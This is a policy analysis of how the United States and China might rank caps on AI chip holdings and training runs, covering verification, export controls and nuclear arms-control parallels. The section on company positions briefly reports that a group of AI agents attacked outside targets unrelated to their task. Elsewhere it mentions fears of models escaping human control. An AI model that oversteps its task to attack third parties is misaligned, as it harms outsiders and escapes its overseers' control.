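Inspectors could check a holdings cap by finding and counting chips. Barnett suggests a central registry and chips that can verify their own location. A run cap is more intrusive, because inspectors have to learn what the chips are doing. Barnett proposes allocating compute through central cloud providers or building counters into the chips. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access. They would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100e together outside monitored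 sites. At the usable speed assumed above, 16 H100e would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a secret run on a single cluster of legal size would take too long to be useful. Their run cap therefore depends on a low limit on cluster size and on inspectors knowing where nearly all the world's AI chips are. They acknowledge that these checks could leak sensitive information.

The table applies each cap to the example of 72 units and 10.

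| Cap | Relative position | Absolute access | Room to grow | Safety | Exposure to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Stays at 7.2 to 1 | All keep what they have | Only through better replacements | Stops the build-up but allows much larger runs on existing chips | Full count at the start, then checks on new chips |
| 50% cut for all | Ratio stays, US lead halves | All lose half | Only through better replacements | Halves the largest possible run | Full count and proof of removal |
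| Equal ceiling of 20 | Falls to 2 to 1, possibly to equality | US loses 52 units, others lose nothing | Only for states below the ceiling | Weakens as more states reach the ceiling | Full count, with proof of removal in the US |
| 2-to-1 ratio cap | Falls to 2 to 1 | Depends on which side adjusts | Depends on the other side's total | Weak unless the totals are fixed too | Repeated counts on both sides |
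| Cluster cap | Totals stay at 7.2 to 1 | No loss, but large sites must split up | Unlimited across enough sites | Limits large runs unless developers train across sites | Mainly at large sites |
| Run cap of 3 × 10²⁷ | Largest run narrows, the rest stays at 7.2 to 1 | All keep their chips | Unlimited in chips | Limits only the very largest runs | Checks on chip use, mainly in the US at first |
| Run cap of 10²⁴ | Largest new run equal for nearly all, the rest stays at 7.2 to 1 | All keep their chips but lose large new models | Unlimited in chips, almost none in run size | Strongest limit on new models, though better algorithms erode it | Checks on chip use almost everywhere |

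## How the United States and its firms would rank the caps

An American government that cared only about staying ahead would rank an equal ceiling last, because a ceiling of 20 units would require only the United States to give up chips. It would most like a ratio cap that held China to a tenth of the American total and left the American total unlimited, but China would have little reason to sign that. A ratio China might sign, such as two to one, would either let China close much of the gap or stop American construction. The government's realistic first choice is therefore no agreement, and it would rank a freeze and a cap on training runs somewhere in the middle.

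The order changes if Washington fears AI more than it fears China. Officials who expected the next few models to escape human control would rank having no agreement near the bottom. They would also prefer a low run cap to a freeze, because a freeze would let American companies combine their existing chips for training runs much larger than today's. Officials who mainly feared China would lean towards the freeze, which keeps the ratio at about seven to one.

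### What the administration has said

President Trump has rejected slowing AI development. In September 2026, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details, and suggested that winning would help with the risks. He also called himself the only guardrail AI needed, as The Irish Times (2026) reported in *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence are part of ‘sick conspiracy’*.

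His adviser David Sacks similarly leaves safety to the companies and describes public worry about AI as "becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported that in June he had put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it. On that estimate, a run cap that held back only American companies for six months would use up most of the lead.

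Trump and Sacks were responding to a call to slow down, and nobody had offered them either cap. Their remarks are good evidence that the administration would prefer no agreement to either cap, but weak evidence about which cap it would rank second. The White House has accepted some arrangements that limit neither chips nor training runs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes its hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a voluntary accord that encouraged companies to let outside evaluators work inside them.

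### Selling chips by the ratio

Export policy shows more clearly how large a lead the administration wants. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Rules issued in January let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do. Officials argue that these sales win market share for American chipmakers and preserve the hardware lead, because Nvidia now makes much better chips.

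In AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), the policy analysts Phillips-Robins and Tan warn that the January rule could allow sales of as many as 2 million chips. In the example where the United States has 72 units of compute and China has 10, those sales would give China 5 more units and lower the ratio from 7.2 to 4.8. An administration prepared to allow this must be willing to let the ratio of total compute fall.

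Phillips-Robins and Tan think the United States should pay more attention to the ratio of its compute to China's. They would let American companies sell China chips only as good as the best ones China can make in commercial quantities. They would also limit the number sold so that the United States kept about eight or nine times as much compute as China. They estimate the present ratio at nine to twelve to one, so their target would leave room for some sales. Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, has proposed a stricter version, in which the government would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below ten to one and allow them again when it rose.

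Whether either rule would allow any sales depends on how many chips smugglers have already brought into China. The United States had 15 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a ratio of eight to one would have allowed China about 1.9 million. If smuggling was at the low end of Epoch AI's range, China had 1.5 million, and American companies could have sold it almost 400,000 more. At the median estimate, China had already reached the limit. Moolenaar's rule would have blocked sales in both cases.

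The limit on China would loosen as American chip holdings grew. If the United States added 16 million H100e in a year, the eight-to-one rule would allow China another 2 million. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would fill less than half of that, leaving room for up to 1.1 million H100e from American companies and other Chinese chipmakers.

The government would need a reliable count of Chinese chips to run such a policy. Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that the administration expected Huawei to make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that one bad estimate could wrongly allow or block a year of orders. They advise officials to decide in advance whether selling China too many chips would be worse than blocking safe sales by American companies.

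Both proposals aim to protect the ratio, and neither limits American holdings. In effect they are ratio caps on China alone, which Washington would enforce through export licences. A supporter of either proposal would like the ratio that a freeze preserves but see no reason to accept its limit on American chips.

### Congress

Moolenaar's proposal is the strongest evidence of a congressional view on compute ratios, but it shows the position of only one member, the chair of the House committee on competition with China. In September, Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as a whole as divided and inactive on AI. The same week, Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, judged it unlikely to act in time to support a slowdown.

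The November elections may have changed that. Rhodium Group reports that the Democrats swept them amid a growing backlash against AI data centres, and candidates of both parties had been distancing themselves from such projects. A member of Congress whose voters oppose a local data centre could support a freeze to stop it, while a run cap would not help those voters. Before the elections, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, urged the two governments to discuss slowing down together.

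*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The poll had no questions about chips or training runs, so it can't show which cap voters would choose. A formal treaty on either cap would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could block it.

### Whether export controls are already a cap

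The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling the hardware. A holdings cap rests on the same idea, but export controls limit other countries' chips and not American ones, so they could be seen as a one-sided holdings cap that the United States has imposed on China.

The aims of the controls have changed over time. Before 2022, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan, the United States generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. The Biden administration decided this was no longer enough and sought to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", in the words of its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered licensing system for chip exports worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced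 that it would not enforce the rule.

In November 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), published a rule against remote access, in which Chinese companies rent American chips in foreign data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

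The rule sets a low threshold for "significant", at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is around 750 H100e. A site of that size could complete a 90-day training run of about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly half the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. The bureau counts linked data centres as one, so a provider can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across small linked sites. For chips rented abroad, the rule is close to a cluster cap on Chinese companies, with compute counted by user.

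Unlike a holdings cap, American export controls set no maximum on the number of chips in China. Chinese companies may install as many Ascend chips as Huawei can make, though controls on chipmaking equipment and memory keep that number down for now. Smuggling has also weakened the export controls. And because China never agreed to them, it has no duty to declare its chips or let anyone count them.

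Washington would still have these controls if it signed nothing, which makes a treaty less attractive. They already slow China's build-up without limiting American construction. A freeze would add a limit on Chinese-made chips and a right to inspect, and both would be worth more to Washington if Huawei did well. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, a freeze at about seven to one would be a good bargain for the United States if Chinese chip production grows quickly, but a poor one if it grows slowly.

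### The security establishment

The November rule also shows who now has power over these decisions. According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC) wrote it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. Rhodium Group calls the episode a coup by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and connects it to reports that Commerce had delayed action against the cloud company Megaspeed. At least for now, officials who want tighter limits on China seem to be prevailing.

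American security officials would probably prefer a freeze on chip holdings to a cap on training runs, but they have reasons to dislike both. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum directing national security agencies to get advanced models faster and to plan for high-security computing. Foreign inspectors would want to count the chips at secret American sites under a freeze, and under a run cap they would also want to know what those chips were computing, which is more sensitive. No American security agency appears to have said publicly which cap it would choose.

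### A freeze or a run cap

If Washington had to agree to a limit, a freeze on chip holdings would protect the advantage that its China hawks care about most. The United States would keep 72 units to China's 10, and China would have formally accepted that ratio. Under a run cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, by contrast, a Chinese company with enough chips could train a model as large as the largest American one.

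Losing the lead in the largest run could matter a great deal, because important abilities may appear first in the most advanced models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, gives the example of the company's own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. The paper argues that if a Chinese company had built the model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. It treats the quality of the best models as the most important part of the competition, ahead of how widely each country uses AI or sells it abroad. On that view, a run cap would take away the most valuable part of the American lead.

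A freeze would also protect the ratio from changes in American policy. Within a year, the administration opened the Chinese market to H200s and then moved to close off rented compute. Under a freeze, Trump could not trade away the lead in a deal with Beijing without withdrawing from the treaty.

The weakness of this argument is the cost to the United States of halting a construction boom. The Supermicro smuggling case implies a price of about $18,000 per H100e. At that price, the chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 would cost around $400 billion, and the American share would be about $300 billion. The price may be too high for newer chips, but the estimate also leaves out buildings and power. A freeze would cancel most of the following year's purchases and leave companies with half-built data centres and no chips to put in them.

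The federal government would be among the losers from a freeze on chip holdings. The Energy Department has chosen four federal sites for data centres in a first round and offered about $1.9 billion for electricity grid improvements. The Wilson Center's audit found no completed data centres attributable to the administration's plan, so a freeze could take effect before the federal sites had any chips. Private lenders are also at risk. In August 2026, Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to build financing platforms that would treat AI hardware as an asset for investors.

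Owners of existing chips would get some of this money back, because a freeze would make chips scarce and let owners charge higher rents. Builders and power companies would get none of it back. Under a run cap, construction could continue, and companies could use the new sites for inference and smaller experiments. Investors might still pay less for a data centre if they knew that no larger model was coming.

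Trump has kept backing data centres even as politicians in both parties avoid them. The cost of a freeze would probably decide his ranking, so he would probably prefer a high run cap, such as 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could reverse that order, because American companies could no longer train any new frontier model, whereas under a freeze they could still train them on the chips they have.

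### What the companies would lose

Anthropic has made the most detailed proposals of any American developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI has begun to speed up the development of new AI and because a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets unrelated to their task. Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies then agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown.

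His November essay turns this into principles for legislation, including speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI. One such limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, and wants to work with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

Amodei therefore wants to regulate how quickly one model leads to the next, rather than impose a run cap or a freeze. Neither the FLOP in a run nor the number of chips measures that pace directly. But he does want to keep the ratio of compute in America's favour. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said that a country two years ahead could spend six months making its models safe, while a country level with its rival could not spare the time. Anthropic's *2028* similarly expects safety talks with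 China to go best when the American lead is large. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up.

Critics see self-interest in Anthropic's wish to slow the AI race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is winning that race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The suspicion fits a freeze on the compute each company uses better than it fits a cap on training runs. A run cap would let weaker developers catch up with Anthropic's largest training run, so Anthropic, as the leader, would have the most to lose. A freeze would do more to protect its position, but would also stop it from renting more chips to serve its customers.

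Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September call, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Leicht said that few companies had engaged with the details and that the industry had yet to agree on what a slower pace means. It could refer to what models can do, how companies divide their compute, or the balance between building new models and running old ones. Their support is therefore little guide to which cap these companies would accept.

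Technology companies also helped create the political resistance that Amodei now faces. Just after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to win "the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

There is less evidence about the big cloud companies. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasts Anthropic's support for stronger export controls in early 2025 with the position of Microsoft and Nvidia. The November rule helps American cloud companies somewhat, because it adds licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries but exempts many buyers headquartered in the United States. Cloud companies would probably tolerate a high run cap, since their customers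 would still need chips for inference. A freeze would raise the rents on their existing chips but stop their expansion. Google also designs chips and trains frontier models, so its interests are harder to separate.

Nvidia has the most to lose from a freeze. If chips last four years, all manufacturers combined would supply only about 3.6 million H100e of replacements in the first two years, less than a sixth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone. An equal ceiling might suit Nvidia better, provided that the treaty made American owners destroy or store their surplus chips, because China and other countries below the ceiling could keep buying. A run cap would not affect sales for inference. According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang opposes tighter export controls because he thinks they push China to become self-reliant, so he would presumably object to any ratio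 cap that limited sales to China.

The following table gives each group's inferred ranking of the caps, where 1 is best. It assumes a ratio cap that holds China to an eighth of the American total, a run cap of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and an equal ceiling of 20 units.

| Group | No agreement | Ratio cap | Run cap | Freeze | Equal ceiling | Firmest public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Rejects a slowdown, backs data centres |
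| China hawks in Congress | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Moolenaar's ten-to-one rule |
| Security agencies | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | The NSC's part in the November rule |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Amodei's essays |
| Cloud companies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Very little |
| Nvidia | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Huang's opposition to tighter controls |

### Whether a treaty would bind only the United States

Some American opponents would reject every cap in the table. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare the expected Chinese violations to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They also argue that inspectors can't usefully limit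 AI, because the same model can draft a legal document or a phishing campaign with no visible change in the hardware. Instead of any treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access. According to a note in the paper, Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section with the inspection argument.

The argument about visible changes is stronger against limits on what people do with AI than against limits on chips, which inspectors can count. To bring the real ratio down from 7.2 to five under a freeze, China would have to hide about 4.4 units, or 1.8 million H100e. That is almost three times Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled into China through 2025, and the chips would need roughly 2 gigawatts of power. China could more easily cheat at the start by leaving some of its existing chips out of its declaration, so the first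 count would matter most.

Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence also weakens the case for their alternative. They cite smuggling and Chinese use of foreign cloud services to show how poorly governments enforce limits on AI hardware, but those are failures of the unilateral controls they want to strengthen. A treaty would at least give American inspectors a right to enter Chinese data centres, and the United States could keep its export controls while the treaty was in force.

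Other writers are more hopeful about checking. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. josefely collects verification methods, including some that one country could use alone and others that need cooperation. Singer supports investing in such tools but calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is unclear what is technically possible.

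*America First*, a Substack essay, asks whether the United States needs China's agreement. If only American companies can build frontier models, the United States could slow down alone for a while without losing its lead. The harm from a treaty that China ignored would then depend on the size of that lead. The United States could delay only briefly if its lead is six to nine months, which is Sacks's figure, and longer if it has the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure through tighter controls.

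The risk of Chinese cheating is greatest under a low run cap. About 320 H100e could complete a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and they would be far easier to hide than the 1.8 million H100e needed to change the ratio under a freeze. Americans who distrust China but still want an agreement therefore have another reason to choose the freeze, or to insist on a full count of Chinese chips before accepting a run cap.

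## How China would rank the caps

China would rank the caps in roughly the reverse of the American order. It would most prefer an equal ceiling of 20 units, which most American groups would like least, because the United States would have to give up 52 units while China could double its own 10. A ratio cap at an eighth of the American total would come last, because it would allow China only 9 units today, forcing it to give up one while the United States kept building.

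How China would rank the other three options (a freeze, a run cap of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and no agreement) depends largely on whether Beijing expects its own chip industry to succeed. No Chinese official appears to have taken a public position on any of the five options. The best available evidence is China's record in nuclear arms control and what its officials and scholars have written about American export controls.

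### What the forecast changes

Rhodium Group's scenarios for strict American controls put the compute gap in 2030 at about five to one if Chinese chip production grows quickly and 17 to one if it grows slowly. A freeze at seven to one would therefore keep China from catching up in the first case, but would stop the gap from widening in the second.

In the slow case, China would also give up very little. Based on Epoch AI's projections for 2028, Chinese firms without foreign memory would make around 1.5 million H100e, while the United States would get about 70 million from Nvidia if it kept its present share. Under a freeze that year, the United States would give up nearly 50 H100e for every one China gave up.

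Beijing would also have to forecast American policy. In Rhodium Group's transactional scenario, the gap narrows to five to one even if Chinese production does not scale up, because Chinese companies can rent American chips. A freeze would therefore help China only if its factories fell short and Washington kept its controls tight. The November rule against remote access made that combination more likely.

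Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave the House committee that Moolenaar chairs evidence for both production forecasts (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). Chan reported that Chinese-made chips took 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90%. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, the designer Cambricon planned another 500,000 processors, and Chinese factories aimed to raise their output of advanced silicon wafers fivefold within two years. Chan thinks American controls have slowed China for now but may speed up its chip industry in the long run.

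Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. The domestic share rose partly because American controls kept Nvidia's best chips out. At about half the speed of an H100, 750,000 Ascend chips equal about 375,000 H100e, less than one unit in the example. Chinese factories also can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so they use older machines in several passes, which ruins many chips and raises the cost of the rest. Chan considers this the main near-term bottleneck, whereas Epoch AI stresses the shortage of memory. If Epoch AI is right, five times as many wafers would not produce five times as many usable chips.

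Beijing talks in public as if it will break through the controls, and its latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to do so. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators were attributing Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. After taking this line, Beijing would have trouble defending a freeze at home, whatever its planners privately expect. Proposing one abroad would also be awkward, because Washington might take the offer as a sign that China expected to fall further behind, and would then have less reason to accept it.

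The value to China of a run cap of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP depends much less on the forecast. On the earlier assumptions about run size, the cap would cut the largest American run by two-thirds and would not affect the largest Chinese run. It would begin to bind China after about nine months if the Chinese chip stock grew at the world rate, or after about 16 months if it doubled every year. China could keep installing chips throughout, and its companies could still match the largest American training run even if its chip factories did badly.

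### Wide use or the largest model

Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and government services, which is the purpose of national programmes such as the "AI Plus" initiative. Chan said they are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Chinese companies have mostly taken the same approach, making their models cheaper to run, letting anyone download them, and putting AI into robots and vehicles.

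Chan did not discuss caps, but if this account is right, a run cap would do China little harm, while a holdings cap would do it a lot. Reading hospital scans with AI mostly takes inference, so thousands more hospitals could start doing it without anyone training a larger model. But they would need more chips, and a freeze would fix the total. With 10 units, China has one H100e for about every 350 people, while the United States has one for every 12. Chinese negotiators might well raise this comparison, since Beijing already defends its military budget by pointing to spending per head. If allowances were proportional to population, China's would be about four times the American one.

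An equal ceiling could also come to hold China back. Twenty units is 8 million H100e, and in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei alone could make that many in five to eight months. If Beijing expected that much output and cared most about spreading AI through the economy, it might prefer the run cap to the equal ceiling.

China's leading AI companies are evidence against this picture. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI. Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind the American leaders, partly through innovation and partly through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. That effort suggests they care about the frontier.

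China's priorities could also change. Chan attributes the focus on efficiency and adoption partly to official policy and partly to a shortage of chips and money. Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. If that shortage eased, more Chinese companies might want to train very large models, and a run cap that had seemed to require little sacrifice when Beijing signed it would start to constrain them.

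For now, Chinese laboratories would have little reason to oppose a cap of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would hold back their American rivals first. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be much harder for them to accept. DeepSeek used about four times that much compute to train R1, so it could not legally repeat work it had already published.

Huawei would probably prefer either run cap to a freeze, which would limit its AI chip business to replacements just as it was trying to expand. Chan describes the company as the lead coordinator of China's effort to make its own chips, a role that presumably gives it some influence in Beijing.

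### What officials and scholars have written about limits

China's official plans call for more computing power. According to Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership*, the action plan on global AI governance that Beijing published in July 2025 makes thirteen recommendations, including building digital infrastructure, supporting the Global South and creating a unified standard for computing power. A freeze would conflict with this plan and with the American one published three days earlier. A run cap would be easier to reconcile with China's plan, because countries could keep building data centres and the plan also favours a widely recognised framework for AI safety.

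Beijing objects strongly to limits that other countries impose on it. Its fullest recent statement on this is a white paper from the State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The office complains that a handful of countries with a "small yard with high fences" mentality restrict developing countries' peaceful use of technology in the name of nonproliferation. A ratio cap on China alone would closely resemble these restrictions.

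Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) discusses a limit based on compute, though in a draft American export rule and not a treaty. The US government withdrew the draft in March. According to press reports, it would have tied export licences to the number of chips a buyer wanted. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would have faced the lightest requirements. For orders of more than 200,000, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI.

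The Fudan scholars argue that a complete ban on sales could push rivals to make their own chips, whereas limits on volume and performance could keep them in a "long-term follower position". The objection to being kept behind also applies to a freeze at seven to one. The scholars also object to American officials inspecting foreign data centres while the United States discloses nothing in return. A treaty could meet that complaint by opening American sites to inspectors as well.

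Chinese officials do not appear to have responded to the American calls in September 2026 to slow AI down. After that month's summit in Washington, Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke of making good use of AI dialogues and jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of the technology, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Those aims are compatible with a cap on chip holdings, a cap on training runs, or no cap at all.

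### The nuclear precedent

China has already refused limits in a field where it is far behind. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. On 3 February, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called this demand "neither fair nor reasonable" because the three countries' nuclear capabilities were "completely on different scales" (Zhang, 2026, *China calls arms control talks with US, Russia 'neither fair nor reasonable'*). On 5 February, he repeated that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" (CCTV+, 2026, *China-FM Briefing/Russia/USA/Nuclear Treaty*).

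Al Jazeera's *Russia says will act responsibly despite New START nuclear treaty expiry* gives estimates of about 600 warheads for China and about 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. The American arsenal is 6.7 times as large as China's, which is very close to the 7.2-to-one ratio in compute. A freeze on chips would lock China into almost the same disparity it cites as its reason for staying out of nuclear talks.

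In the white paper, China's State Council Information Office argues instead that countries with the largest nuclear arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" and should make drastic, verifiable and legally binding cuts. The other nuclear states should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". Applied to chips, this reasoning supports an equal ceiling, under which the United States would cut its stock by nearly three-quarters and China would cut nothing.

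China might endorse an equal ceiling without expecting to sign one. Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* says Beijing has long used this formula to justify avoiding substantive nuclear arms control. China could do the same with chips by calling for a ceiling that Washington was sure to reject while it kept building.

The comparison with warheads probably understates how much China would dislike a freeze. Beijing says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires, and a few hundred warheads can deter a country that has thousands. But there is no obvious point at which an economy has enough compute.

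China's nuclear position may be softening. Xi Jinping, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps towards limits. But Xi's own statement omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. That morning, Trump had told Fox News that China was willing to stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own.

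China has not published such an offer, so Trump's word is the only evidence for it. If it is real, it would halve the American arsenal and reduce the ratio to about 3.3 to one. The equivalent for chips would be for China to stop at 10 units while the United States cut from 72 to 36. None of the five options combines a Chinese freeze with a large American cut. The reported offer suggests that Beijing might accept a limit on its own growth if the United States gave enough in return.

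China has been more willing to limit nuclear testing than to limit its arsenal. In 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban test explosions by every party without limiting their weapons, much as a run cap would ban very large training runs without limiting chips. The treaty put China at a disadvantage because the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests by then and China 45, which left American weapons designers with a large lead in data. A run cap would similarly let American companies keep any models they had already trained above the limit. Neither country has ratified the test ban, and American officials accuse China of testing again.

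The nearest nuclear equivalent of a freeze is a proposed treaty to ban production of the material for bombs, which could leave existing stocks in place. China supports negotiating one if it is nondiscriminatory and all the key countries take part. This support has required little of China, because diplomats have tried for decades to start the negotiations without success.

### Declaring a baseline

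China would have trouble declaring its stock at the start of a freeze, because smuggled chips made up roughly a third of it at the end of 2025. If China declared them, it would admit the scale of the smuggling, and inspectors might use serial numbers to trace the suppliers. If it left them out and the share was still a third, its limit would be about 6.7 units instead of 10, and the treaty would fix the gap at almost 11 to one. China would also be violating the treaty from its first day if it kept using the undeclared chips.

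A freeze would also tempt governments to overstate their chip holdings, because whatever a state declares becomes its allowance. In most arms control agreements, the worry is the opposite, that states will hide weapons. If China declared 12 units when it had 10, it could later legally install the missing two units, or 800,000 H100e. That is nearly as much as the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 across all Ascend models. Inspectors who counted the chips promptly would notice that some were missing. They would have more trouble deciding whether broken chips count, or how to rate an Ascend chip that rarely reaches its advertised speed. American companies would have the same incentive to count everything, and they have more chips waiting in warehouses.

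Rented compute raises a similar problem. In the earlier example, Chinese companies rent 3 units in Malaysia, so China has 13 units if the treaty counts chips by user. Declaring the rented units would raise China's allowance, but it would also show Washington which foreign data centres to investigate under the November rule. The baseline date also matters, because if it predated the rule and Chinese companies then lost their rented chips, China could fill the gap with 3 units of its own.

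Official doctrine makes a full declaration less likely. China's State Council Information Office says that each country should decide for itself how much to disclose about its nuclear weapons, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present. A country could meet that standard without giving any numbers.

But China does accept intrusive inspection under some treaties. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. According to the white paper, this is more than any other country. The convention bans the same weapons for everyone, so its inspectors do not check whether China has less than the United States. China might therefore tolerate inspectors more easily under a run cap or an equal ceiling, which would set one rule for all, than under a freeze.

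Neither an equal ceiling nor a run cap would require such an exact baseline from China. Under an equal ceiling of 20 units, China would only have to show that it was below 20, and it would comply even if it had nearly twice as many chips as outsiders think. Under a run cap, China's allowance would not depend on how many chips it held, although inspectors would still need to find the sites large enough for a run that breaks the cap.

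The table gives China's inferred ranking, where 1 is best, using the same terms as the American table. The ranking assumes that Washington keeps its controls tight and that Beijing cares most about its position relative to the United States.

| Option | Chip production succeeds | Chip production fails | Firmest public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling | 1 | 1 | Demand that the largest nuclear powers cut first |
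| Run cap | 2 | 3 | Chan on wide use of AI, signature of the test ban |
| No agreement | 3 | 4 | Refusal to join nuclear talks |
| Freeze | 4 | 2 | Objection to limits between very unequal forces |
| Ratio cap | 5 | 5 | Criticism of export controls |

If Beijing cares more about wide use of AI than about its relative position, the freeze falls from second place even when production fails, because China would still want the few million H100e that its factories could add. The run cap would then move up. Because the run cap never ranks below third, it is the less risky choice for a government that does not know how its chip industry will do.

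### What the 2026 summits agreed

The two governments have started to discuss AI but have not yet agreed on any limits. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

In September, just before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The leaders adopted the idea. The outcomes of the visit include a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits,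 with the next round in November (Xinhua, state news agency, in Global Times, *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, 2026).

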